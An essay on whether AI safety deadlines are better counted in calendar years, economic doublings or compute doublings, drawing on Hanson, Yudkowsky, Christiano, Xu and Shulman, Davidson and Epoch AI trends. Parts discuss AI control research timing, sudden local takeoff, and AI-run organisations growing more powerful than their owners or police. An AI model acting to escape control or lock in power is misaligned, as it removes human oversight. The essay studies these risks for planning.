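# Measuring AI safety deadlines in economic doublings rather than calendar years

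## Measuring time in doublings

People who plan for dangerous AI have to judge how much time remains before AI systems can do very large harm, and whether safety research and new laws can be ready by then. Most of them measure that time in calendar years. A smaller group, of whom the economist Robin Hanson is the best known, counts doublings of the world economy, and others count doublings of the computing power used for AI.

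Ten doublings of the world economy take 150 years if each takes 15 years, and ten months if each takes one month. Either way, the economy ends up about a thousand times larger (2 to the tenth power is 1,024). Whether a safety planner should count doublings or calendar time depends on what else speeds up. If research, institutions and hazards all speed up along with the economy, ten months might allow as much useful work as 150 years do now. But if a parliament still needs a year to pass a law and a long experiment still runs for a year, ten months is too short for either.

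Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) says the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, and argues from the size of earlier accelerations that a future economy could double every week to every month. It puts those accelerations at between 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a doubling time of about three weeks to three months, so the one-month figure is within that range but the one-week figure is too short.

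### What doubles, and how to convert

Gross world product is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Hanson's essay describes it as "basically everything of value produced globally", including bananas, submarines and magazine articles. Adjusting for inflation makes a large difference. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and prices to rise by 4.7%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Without the adjustment, output would seem to grow by nearly 8% a year and double in about nine years, but more than half of that growth would come from higher prices.

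Economists must also decide how to add up output from countries with different currencies and price levels. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives its baseline forecast both at market exchange rates and with the fund's usual weights, which correct for differences in what money buys and give poorer countries a larger share of the total. Since the IMF expects emerging and developing economies to grow by 3.7% in 2026 and advanced economies by 2.1%, the choice of weights affects the world growth figure and therefore the length of a doubling. This makes a doubling a less exact unit than a year, apart from any uncertainty in forecasting it.

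Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running AI. Engineers count it in basic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Compute has been growing far faster than the economy, so a doubling of compute takes much less time than a doubling of economic output.

The doubling time of either quantity is how long it would take to double at its present growth rate. An economic doubling is one doubling of gross world product, used as a unit of elapsed time. An economic doubling is like a mile on a road, and the doubling time is like the minutes a mile takes at the driver's present speed. If the driver speeds up, each mile takes fewer minutes but is still the same length.

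Two formulas convert between growth and doublings. The first counts how many doublings separate two dates:

number of doublings = log2(end ÷ start)

Here "start" and "end" are the sizes of the economy on the two dates, and log2 of a number is how many times 1 must double to reach it. An economy that grows eightfold has doubled three times, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The number of doublings can also be a fraction. Growth of 41% is about half a doubling, because growing by 41% twice doubles the economy.

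The second formula gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ g

In this formula, ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and g is the continuous growth rate, which compounds at every instant. The formula comes from the equation for steady growth, in which an economy of size Y reaches Y × e^(gt) after t years. The economy has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, which gives t = ln 2 ÷ g. Official statistics give the growth rate from one year to the next, r, which is slightly larger than g. The two are related by g = ln(1 + r).

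The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) outlook of December 4, 2026 projects world growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, as Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reported. At 3.2% a year, g = ln(1.032) = 0.0315, so the world economy doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.0315 = 22 years. At 3%, doubling takes a little over 23 years. Applied to the three years together, the first formula gives log2(1.032 × 1.033 × 1.033) = 0.14, so on the OECD's projections the world economy would complete about a seventh of a doubling between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028.

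Small changes in the growth rate change the doubling time considerably. In September the OECD had forecast growth of 2.9% for 2026, which implies a doubling time of 24 years. An upward revision of 0.3 percentage points shortened that by more than two years. The IMF's figures give a similar spread. Growth of 3.5% for 2025, as reported by ABC News, implies a doubling time of 20 years, while the 3.1% that the fund forecasts for 2026 implies 23 years.

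These rates are all well below the roughly 4.7% a year needed for the often-quoted doubling time of 15 years. Hanson took that figure from estimates of world output over the past 7,000 years, in which the industrial economy approaches a 15-year doubling. It is still used, although actual growth has been slower. Converting an old estimate requires knowing which doubling time its author had in mind. Thirty years is two doublings at Hanson's pace but only about 1.4 at the OECD's, and ten doublings would take 150 years at Hanson's pace and 220 at the OECD's.

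### When the units part

As long as growth is steady, measuring a plan in doublings instead of years doesn't change it. If the economy always doubles every 22 years, a deadline one doubling away is also 22 years away, and a planner can convert between the two units as easily as between miles and kilometres.

The units diverge only when the growth rate changes. In mathematical terms, the number of doublings between two dates is the sum of all the growth between them, divided by ln 2:

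number of doublings = (1 ÷ ln 2) × ∫ g(t) dt

Years convert to doublings at a fixed rate only when g is constant, in which case the integral is g times the number of years. Otherwise, the same ten years may contain half a doubling or a hundred, depending on how fast the economy grows during them.

A made-up case shows what follows for safety work. Suppose that some piece of research would take 22 years at today's pace, which is one economic doubling, and that dangerous AI would arrive in 15 years, which is 0.68 of a doubling. If growth stays at 3.2%, the research finishes seven years too late in whichever unit the planner counts. Now suppose instead that growth holds for ten years and that the economy then starts to double every year. The result depends on which clock the research really follows, and on which clock the danger follows:

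| | Danger arrives after 15 years | Danger arrives after 0.68 of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| **Research needs 22 years** | 7 years late | almost 12 years late |
| **Research needs one doubling** | about 4.5 years early | about 4 months late |

Ten years at the old pace cover 0.45 of a doubling, and the remaining 0.55 takes six and a half months at the new, faster pace. Research that needs one doubling therefore takes about ten and a half years. A danger that comes after 0.68 of a doubling arrives less than three months after growth speeds up.

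If research and danger both depend on economic growth in the same way, a change in the growth rate alters the calendar time between them but not which comes first. Faster growth can save a plan if it speeds up only the research, or ruin it if it speeds up only the danger. A planner who picks one unit for the whole plan without asking what each part depends on is assuming that growth affects every part equally.

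Calendar years and doublings also diverge when growth in compute slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how compute affects an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the system completes half the time. The paper tracks OpenAI's spending on compute from 2018 to 2025 and extends it to 2030 using the company's own forecasts, in which spending grows more slowly. In this scenario, which the paper calls primarily illustrative, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The milestone slips by four years but stays about the same number of compute doublings away, because each doubling takes longer. Both dates rest on the trend as it stood in 2025, and AI has advanced faster since, so the dates are less useful than the mechanism.

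How much the choice between years and doublings matters depends on how much growth might change, and recent decades suggest less change than the longer record does. Hanson's essay cites figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison in which world growth was relatively steady from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous technical change. At a steady growth rate, each doubling takes the same number of years, so planners in those decades could treat the two units as roughly interchangeable. They are not interchangeable over longer periods. *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds that growth rates in the historical estimates range over five orders of magnitude, and concludes that a constant rate is a poor model for them. It also notes that acceleration has reversed over the last 50 years, and leaves open how much weight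 the long trend deserves. Economic historians also disagree about whether past growth rose in steps or accelerated continuously.

According to Xinhua, the OECD estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if people use it more widely and intensively. If all of that were added to growth of 3.2%, the economy would double in 19 to 21 years instead of 22, so a plan written in years would still be roughly right in doublings. The case for measuring in doublings depends on much larger changes in growth, which could follow if AI took over most work. The world has not seen such growth so far, but current figures cannot rule it out because they describe an economy in which people still do nearly all the work.

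### What a safety planner has to time

The question "how long do we have?" covers several lengths of time, and they need not follow the same clock.

One is the time researchers need to find out how to make powerful AI systems safe and to test the answer. It depends on the number of researchers and the compute they have for experiments, both of which a richer world could increase. It also depends on serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another and that extra workers cannot shorten. For example, a team needs at least a year to study how a system behaves over a year of use, however large its budget, unless it can find a faster test that gives the same answer.

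The governance window is the period in which a law, treaty or rule can still change how AI turns out. It seldom closes on a single day. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, a 2017 blog post, Hanson says that improvements become harder to make later mainly because features of a design become entrenched as other things come to depend on them. He adds that people may still find very difficult changes worth making if control matters enough. On that account the window narrows as a technology spreads, which suggests a link to growth. But the people who must act within the window work through elections, sessions of parliament and rounds of negotiation, most of which are scheduled by calendar date.

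Warning time is the gap between the first clear sign of danger and the last moment at which action helps. Its length in years can shrink while its length in doublings stays the same. A warning that comes half a doubling ahead gives 11 years at today's pace of growth, but about two weeks in an economy that doubles every month. The sign must also be clear to the people who would act, because warning time passes without a response if experts recognise the sign and governments ignore it. According to AI Impacts' summary of his views, Hanson worries that loud public alarm before the problem is acute will teach people to dismiss such concerns as fear-mongering, so that they take the real danger less seriously when it comes.

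A plan works only if these lengths fit together. The research must be ready while rules can still put it to use, and any step that waits for a warning must take less time than the warning allows. Such comparisons make sense only in a common unit, and planners have three to choose from:

- A calendar year is the same length whatever the economy or the AI industry does.
- An economic doubling passes each time gross world product doubles, however long that takes.
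- A compute doubling passes each time the compute that goes into AI doubles, however long that takes.

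## The case for economic doublings

Robin Hanson starts his argument for counting in economic doublings with the pace of social change. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he writes that some fields innovate faster than others, but most social rates of change are "near the doubling time of the economy". If the economy takes about 15 years to double, firms, professions and laws should also take on the order of 15 years to change a great deal.

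Hanson applies this to a future in which software does nearly all jobs. Slow human population growth would no longer limit such an economy, and he estimates that it might double every month. His first guess is that social rates of change would speed up together, and anyone who expects one to lag or move faster needs a specific reason. The post gives no measurements of social rates, so this is more a starting assumption than a finding.

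The case for economic doublings rests on Hanson's view that economies now grow mainly through innovation, and that an economy doubles only when people have, on average, doubled their abilities across all its sectors. If so, each doubling represents a roughly fixed amount of progress. If each sector keeps its pace relative to the others, an economy that goes from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month will reach any given invention 180 times faster.

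Hanson counts ways of controlling software among those inventions. He expects them to improve about as fast as software itself, because people have long improved their machines and organisations and their control of them together. People learned to control rulers, guilds, firms and government agencies mostly by watching real ones go wrong. Even if human researchers fall behind, he adds, people could copy methods that work within advanced software, which will consist of many parts, some of which will try to keep control over others. People and software could also share the same institutions, since a law that stops programs from stealing from one another might protect people from theft too. He hopes only that people will be "at least modestly protected in the short run".

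The argument also depends on failures of control staying small enough to learn from. Hanson expects most software to do narrow tasks, where the main dangers are that it works badly or that an enemy seizes it. He accepts that misdirected goals could do real harm in software with a wider scope, such as software that invests, manages or governs, but chiefly to the people who chose to rely on it. For example, investors could lose their money, and citizens who let the police use AI to decide whom to jail could be jailed themselves. He expects such losses to grow slowly in scale as the world coordinates over larger areas, but still to be local.

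### Twenty doublings and ten months

Hanson's best-known calculation in doublings concerns brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains that do what those brains do. He calls them "ems" and thinks they will probably arrive before human-level AI of the usual kind, which people build by writing programs and training them on data. Some critics say the order hardly matters, because emulations would go on to create the other kind within hours. Hanson answers them in four steps:

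1. At past rates of progress, the usual kind of AI needs two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield.
2. An economy that doubles every 15 years doubles twenty times in three centuries.
3. If emulations arrive when AI has covered half the distance, ten doublings remain.
4. If the emulation economy doubles every month, those ten doublings take ten months.

The first step uses progress estimates that Hanson collected from AI researchers he knew, and critics object that the computing power behind that progress was growing enormously. The other steps are arithmetic, except for the assumption that AI research speeds up in proportion to the rest of the economy. If it does, emulations would shorten the time needed for the remaining work from 150 years to ten months, while the amount of work would stay the same. The same would hold for research on controlling AI.

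Hanson considers two ways emulations might change these proportions. They might help AI research in particular, since researchers could inspect and alter working models of brains, though he doubts this would even double its relative speed. But the economy might also grow partly by making more emulations, and each doubling would then contain less innovation. The result also changes if the doubling time is today's 22 years instead of his 15.

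| Assumption | Doublings left when emulations arrive | Time left if the economy doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| **Hanson's main case** | 10 | 10 months |
| **Emulations double the relative speed of AI research** | 5 | 5 months |
| **Half of all growth comes from making more emulations** | 20 | 20 months |
| **The economy now doubles every 22 years** | about 7 | about 7 months |

Critics who expect emulations to finish the job in hours imagine, for example, a million emulated researchers, each 100 times as good as today's average and running a million times as fast, replacing a field of a thousand people. If progress rises in proportion to their combined effort, it becomes a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work take a tenth of a second.

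Hanson replies that a million such emulations would cost at least as much as a trillion running at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. The same spending could also speed up research in every other field that does not wait on slow physical processes, leaving AI's relative pace about the same. He adds that progress rises more slowly than the number of researchers, perhaps with its square root. This alone would not produce his estimate of ten months, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that multiple three centuries of work would still take only about eight hours. The estimate depends on the cost of emulations and on the rest of the economy speeding up too.

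### People who do not speed up

Hanson expects typical emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one economic doubling. If the economy doubles every month, that means about 1,200 times human speed. Ten doublings would then give emulations at least a thousand years of experience in ten months, during which a human official would have time for one annual budget.

Hanson acknowledges that this difference puts people at risk. He writes in *An Outside View of AI Control* that wars and revolutions can also become more frequent as the doubling time falls. If the economy doubled every month, there would be 180 times as many per calendar year as at his figure for the present pace. He considers it a robust pattern that people who stay at the old speed face more danger per year of their own experience, unless they find protectors who live at the new speed.

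Suppose, for illustration, that every economic doubling brings a 5% chance of an upheaval that ruins the people caught in it. With a 15-year doubling time, a person faces that chance once every 15 years. With monthly doubling, the person faces it twelve times a year, and the risk of at least one upheaval in a year is 46%. An emulation that experiences a century per doubling still faces only a 5% risk per subjective century. Because the risk per doubling is the same in every case, a planner who counted only doublings would miss the rise in yearly risk, which is the change that matters most to people.

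Hanson's remedy is to have allies who live at the new speed, either emulations or advanced software. This helps only if the allies stay loyal, so the control problem remains. The protection he hopes for "in the short run" could also be brief in calendar time. If the economy doubles every month, an institution that lasts a hundred doublings would be remarkably durable relative to the pace of growth, but a person would outlive it in a little over eight years.

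### Why Hanson would wait

If research on control speeds up with everything else, most of it can happen later. Hanson drew that conclusion in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, because people will know more about AI later and resources saved now will have grown by then. Spending early makes sense only if early effort has some special leverage, and he had not heard a convincing argument that it does, apart from the possibility of a very sudden takeoff.

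His main example is people in the year 1000 working on today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could have done little of use, because they knew nothing about the weapons, companies or police forces involved. He thinks it would have been silly for them to build a research field on nuclear war. In his view, a field is worth building only "just before you want to use" it, so the time until people need it should roughly match the time it takes to build. He considers even a factor of ten between the two too much.

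The comparison is persuasive largely because the gap is a thousand years. A physicist who started thinking about nuclear war in 1935 would have been ten years early, and nobody would now call that silly. Hanson's rule about fields allows for this, since it depends on how far off the need is.

Hanson also argues that people find and fix faults best when they have a real design in front of them. Engineers examining a nuclear plant for safety imagine possible accidents by going through a particular plan and asking which pipe might burst or which strut might break. He doubts that anyone can do this for a machine known only by an abstract description. Most technologies also fail often and on a small scale, as cars do, so people can study actual failures. He allows for exceptions, such as weapons that rival states would do better to ban before either builds them, but he expects few.

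Even so, AI Impacts recorded him as saying that some people should always be asking whether the time has come, and that a hundred would probably be enough. He had no objection to work on computer security or deepfakes, which were already causing trouble. His main complaint was that AI risk took up so much of the attention of the few people who think seriously about the future. He also suggested a tracking system that would show when to start building the field. It could use ratings, collected over 20 years, of how automated some 800 kinds of American jobs were. Up to 2019 the features that predicted automation had hardly changed, and he thought a break in that pattern might be visible.

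For people who want to spend money or effort now, *An Outside View of AI Control* offers two alternatives to studying AI control. They can save, or they can improve the institutions that already keep organisations in check. Hanson's example of an improvement is futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets guide policy choices.

Hanson's own view that designs become entrenched makes waiting harder to defend. His *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* adds that larger and more complex systems suffer more from entrenchment in percentage terms. After ten doublings, the economy would be about a thousand times larger, and reformers would have far more to rebuild. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher to whom he was replying, was less worried because he expected later output to dwarf everything made before, so that a small share of it would be enough to redesign old systems. Waiting is therefore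 easier to defend on Christiano's view of entrenchment than on Hanson's. Hanson's point that people may still make costly changes for the sake of control assumes that they will still have the means to do so.

### The dispute over sudden local takeoff

The argument so far assumes that AI develops as part of a wider economy. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to a dominant one. In a sudden local takeoff, often called "foom", one small project quickly outgrows the rest of the world. World output would have barely changed when the takeoff began, so almost no time would pass between safety and disaster, measured in economic doublings. People also could not learn from small failures. Hanson accepts that if AI arrives this way, the only chance to influence it comes beforehand, and since nobody could predict the date, the work would have to start at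 once.

He puts the disagreement in terms of how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any moment, the chance is half a percent in any one year and about 5% over ten years. If it depends on thousands of small advances, the total time might vary by only 10% or so, and the chance that it arrives in the next decade is close to zero. People have a strong reason to hurry only in the first case, even though the average wait is the same in both.

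Hanson thinks the evidence favours small advances. He told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that the pattern is the same in every academic field, including mathematics. The performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 rose fairly smoothly. He granted that AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go far better than earlier programs, looked like a jump. But he recalled an analysis in which the jump disappeared when progress was plotted against the computing power used instead of time.

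Hanson has also argued from the history of AI research. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, he writes that in 60 years of work, the high-level architecture of AI systems has made only a modest difference to how well they perform. He compares the idea of a lone genius whose machine takes over the world to "a super-villain comic book plot". Hanson accepts that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from one underlying innovation. But those were the three largest innovations in history, and in each case large parts of the existing world grew together.

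The opposing view comes chiefly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who once shared a blog with Hanson. In their debate there, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, whose costs were about to fall so low that it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the order of the invention of animal brains or human brains. He believes self-improving AI belongs in that class. Both therefore think a local takeoff would need an extraordinary innovation, but they disagree about whether AI will supply one.

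Human evolution matters to both sides because it seems to show a modest change having vast effects. Hanson thinks human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, with somewhat better abilities to watch, copy and speak, and that these abilities let humans cross the threshold for accumulating knowledge through culture. This counts against the idea that intelligence depends on one brilliant design. It also shows that a small improvement can transform the world if it crosses the right threshold, and data on the usual size of innovations cannot rule out another such threshold. Hanson named evidence that would change his mind, including a major architectural difference between human and other primate brains, or experiments in which a better architecture made an AI system a hundred times better rather than 10% better.

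Other critics object to any use of historical trends. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the example of a nuclear bomb powerful enough to wreck the world economy in minutes. That is far faster than any past economic transition, but nobody would conclude that the bomb was harmless. The post objects that Hanson gives no rule for when a trend applies. This is a fair objection to any claim that past growth rates make a sudden disaster impossible. Hanson, however, considers a local takeoff possible but unlikely, and the bomb example gives no reason to think it likely.

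The idea still has prominent defenders. Roughly the first two thirds of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the story of a runaway intelligence that writers worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008, according to *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk. Others doubt the idea, including some who take AI risk very seriously. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcast host Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving themselves probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably".

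People can also fear AI without expecting a local takeoff. Christiano described autonomous organisations, trained to maximise profit, that become much more powerful than their owners or the police. Hanson argues in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* that governments, courts and competitors will mostly have the same advanced abilities as such an organisation, so evading the law should be no easier than it is today. Christiano also thought that AI might permanently lock in the distribution of power, because machines could preserve their owners' values indefinitely. Hanson doubts this because it has so far been harder to keep values stable in large systems than in small ones. He adds that even if values did lock in, people could save now and buy influence when it came up for sale. That would work only for people who still had enough wealth then, and only if the powerful were willing to sell.

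### Long timelines and fast AI

Hanson's advice to wait also depends on his long timeline. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. Impressive demonstrations had led him to leave graduate school in physics in the early 1980s to work on AI, and he had concluded that such demonstrations recur every decade and mislead people each time. After ChatGPT's release, he restated his position and again said it was too early to learn much about controlling future systems.

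AI has since advanced much faster than this view suggests. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers came closer but also underestimated it, and those who slightly overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies. Even Ord, who is cautious by the standards of 2026, says that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, while Hanson's median estimate is more than 120 years away.

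The gap is even wider when measured in doublings. Hanson published his estimate of AI's rate of progress in 2012. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, the world economy would have doubled about once since 2012 at its recent pace, compared with the twenty doublings in his calculation.

Hanson proposed a test that does not depend on demonstrations. He would start to worry about AI displacing people when AI earns a large share of what the world pays for work, a share he said was very low and rising very slowly. That share has since begun to rise faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an explosion in AI revenue first among the reasons forecasters brought their dates forward. According to the same review, AI still struggles to run a business, which is much closer to the wide-ranging work Hanson has in mind than a written test is.

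Hanson's rule about research fields leads to different advice depending on when human-level AI will arrive. Under the rule, building a field now is far too early if human-level AI is more than a century away, but timely if it is ten years away and a field takes about ten years to build. Hanson partly accepted this in 2019, when his interviewers at AI Impacts described research that assumes existing techniques will produce human-level AI within 20 years. He had no objection to the research on that assumption and disputed only how likely it was. A planner can therefore agree with him about how societies change and still reject his advice to wait.

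Recent progress also tests the assumption that rates speed up together. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas report that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. They agree with him that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable guess. At 4.5%, the economy would take almost 16 years to double, so all AI progress before about 2041 would fall within a single economic doubling.

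Hanson has always accepted that some fields move faster than others, and his claim that rates will speed up together is about an economy in which software already does most of the work. So AI could advance much faster than the rest of the economy for years, while still a small part of it, without contradicting him. But dangerous AI might arrive during those years. If it does, the number of economic doublings left will be a poor guide to how near it is, and safety research will have to keep up with AI while most of the economy is still moving at its old pace.

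## The case for compute doublings

At its present pace, the world economy completes little more than a quarter of a doubling in six years. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, grows far faster. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or about 13 doublings. People who count in compute doublings think those 13 doublings are a better guide for planners to how close dangerous AI has come than the six years or the quarter of an economic doubling.

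Their case depends on how ability responds to compute. They hold that multiplying compute by a given factor brings about the same gain wherever it starts, so that ability rises with the logarithm of compute:

ability = a + b × log2(C)

If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to ability, going from 1,000 units to 2,000 helps as much as going from one to two, although it takes a thousand times as many extra units. Ability then improves steadily only while compute grows exponentially. If compute instead rose by one unit a year, starting from one, the first doubling would take one year, the second two and the third four.

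If dangerous AI requires a certain amount of compute, the deadline is the number of doublings between today's compute and that amount. The calendar date then depends on how fast people add compute. Nobody knows how much compute is needed, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Effective compute

Researchers also find better algorithms and better training data, which let them reach the same ability with less compute. To count both kinds of progress in one unit, they use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as follows:

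effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

A new method's efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given ability. If a company finds a method four times as efficient and also doubles its training compute, its effective compute rises eightfold. That is three doublings, two from the method and one from the extra compute.

The definition works less well for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. By the formula, this is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But developers could not have used that gain to surpass the larger model, which they had to train first.

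### The compute behind Hanson's estimate

Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, used the logarithmic view to argue against Robin Hanson's estimate that AI is centuries from human level. Xu based his argument on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human level in 20 years. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, and extrapolating linearly from the answers gives 372 years.

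Xu and Shulman point out that the compute available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years before the survey. A straight-line extension assumes that such growth continues for the whole 372 years. They work out what that would mean:

1. World output grows by 3.5% a year, and spending on the largest training run grows with it, by a factor of about 10^5.
2. The price of compute falls tenfold every 7.7 years, so each dollar buys 10^48 times as much.
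3. The largest training run therefore uses about 10^53 times more compute than in 2020.
4. GPT-3, which they take as the frontier in 2020, needed about 10^23 operations, so the run in 2392 uses 10^76.

They left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made the total larger still.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that all animal nervous systems throughout evolution performed about 10^41 operations. A run of 10^76 operations would be 10^35 times as large. It would also require more energy than the Earth's supply could have provided. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so all the sunlight that has ever reached the planet could power roughly 10^55 erasures. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation and without a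 designer. Xu and Shulman conclude that an estimate with such implications must be wrong.

Growth by a factor of 10^53 is 176 doublings. If training compute could somehow keep growing at its recent pace, those doublings would take 76 years, so changing the unit alone cuts Hanson's wait by about four fifths. Xu and Shulman argue that 176 is far too many. The largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Cotra's figure for evolution is about 47 doublings above that, and human engineers may need much less compute than evolution did.

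Xu uses savings to explain how sensible people could give such misleading percentages. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, after 217 years. A saver who multiplied that time by ten would expect to need 2,174 years in all, although only 24 remained. Counting factors of ten instead gives the right answer, because the dollar becomes $10, the first of ten tenfold increases, after 24 years.

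The AI researchers may have made a similar mistake even when their progress is plotted against the logarithm of compute. Xu and Shulman think perceived progress is concentrated in the last orders of magnitude. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history and more than 90% of the growth in brain size, but few people would rate a chimpanzee-level AI as 90% of the way to human level. Human brains are less than ten times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the difference in ability is enormous. In the surveys, too, 44% of those who answered Hanson's question about trends said progress was accelerating, as did 67% in a larger 2016 survey.

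If most visible progress comes late, an AI system that still looks far from human level may be only a few doublings away. If training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, the last ten doublings would take a little over four years. A planner who judged the remaining distance by the previous 20 years of progress would expect to have much longer.

The argument weakens the 372-year figure most. The same straight-line method gives 36 years when applied to all respondents in the 2016 survey, and 142 years for those who had worked in their subfield for at least 20 years. Xu and Shulman calculate that 142 years would imply a run of 10^43 operations, which is high but only about a hundred times Cotra's figure for evolution.

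A defender of long timelines could also reply that researchers might not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited compute. That reply would be hard for Hanson to make, because he has suggested that good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful and that people need better hardware to try them out. If so, faster growth in compute should bring faster progress in algorithms.

### Counting attempts

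In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson calculated how the choice of unit changes the estimated chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a given date. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the research and that it had not yet succeeded. He then asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

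He started from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from its record so far. After N failed attempts and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in N + 2. If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance that the next 16 years would also fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

which leaves 20% for success by 2036. But the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year, and Davidson thought this far too high. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and chose 1 in 300 for the first year. With his other central assumptions, the chance in any later year becomes 1 in 300 + N, and the chance of success by 2036 falls to 4%.

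Davidson called the result a "semi-informative prior", meaning a starting estimate that uses a little general knowledge and that people should revise as they learn how AI works. He then tried different definitions of an attempt. One was each 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have worked on AI, and another was each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. The second definition assumes the logarithmic view, because every doubling of compute contains the same number of 1% increases and so the same number of chances to succeed.

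| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A calendar year** | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| **1% more researcher-years** | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| **1% more compute** | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The chance rises down each column largely because Davidson expected researcher numbers and compute to grow quickly, which means more attempts in the same 16 years. But the change of unit explains only part of the rise from 4% to 15%. When he kept the 1956 starting date and his other central assumptions, measuring in compute gave 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million by 2036, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He reached 15% by averaging in estimates based on brains and evolution, some of which ignore the failures of earlier decades because computers were then too weak to succeed.

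The result also depends on how many doublings of compute one doubling of research is worth. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Davidson estimated that total researcher-years had doubled once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. If it were worth ten, the $100 million case would give 4.4%, almost the same as the result from counting years.

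Davidson gave each of the three units an initial weight of 30%, reserved 10% for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% overall. Forecasters now have almost six more years of evidence, so his probabilities are mainly of historical interest. His spending assumptions show how much the units can diverge. In the $100 million case, the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 11 doublings more than GPT-3. Grok 4 came close to that in 2025. By then, almost all the compute attempts in that case had passed, compared with fewer than a third of the calendar attempts.

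### How fast the doublings pass

The growth rates on Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, differ so much between inputs that a deadline in "compute doublings" means little until the planner says which compute is doubling. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so it doubles every 0.693 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years. If dangerous AI needed ten more doublings, about a thousand times more compute than now, they would take 4.3 years at that rate. They would take 7.6 years if training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips does.

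| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute of leading language models** | 5× | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |
| **Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter** | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.6 years |
| **Chip performance per dollar** | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 17 years |

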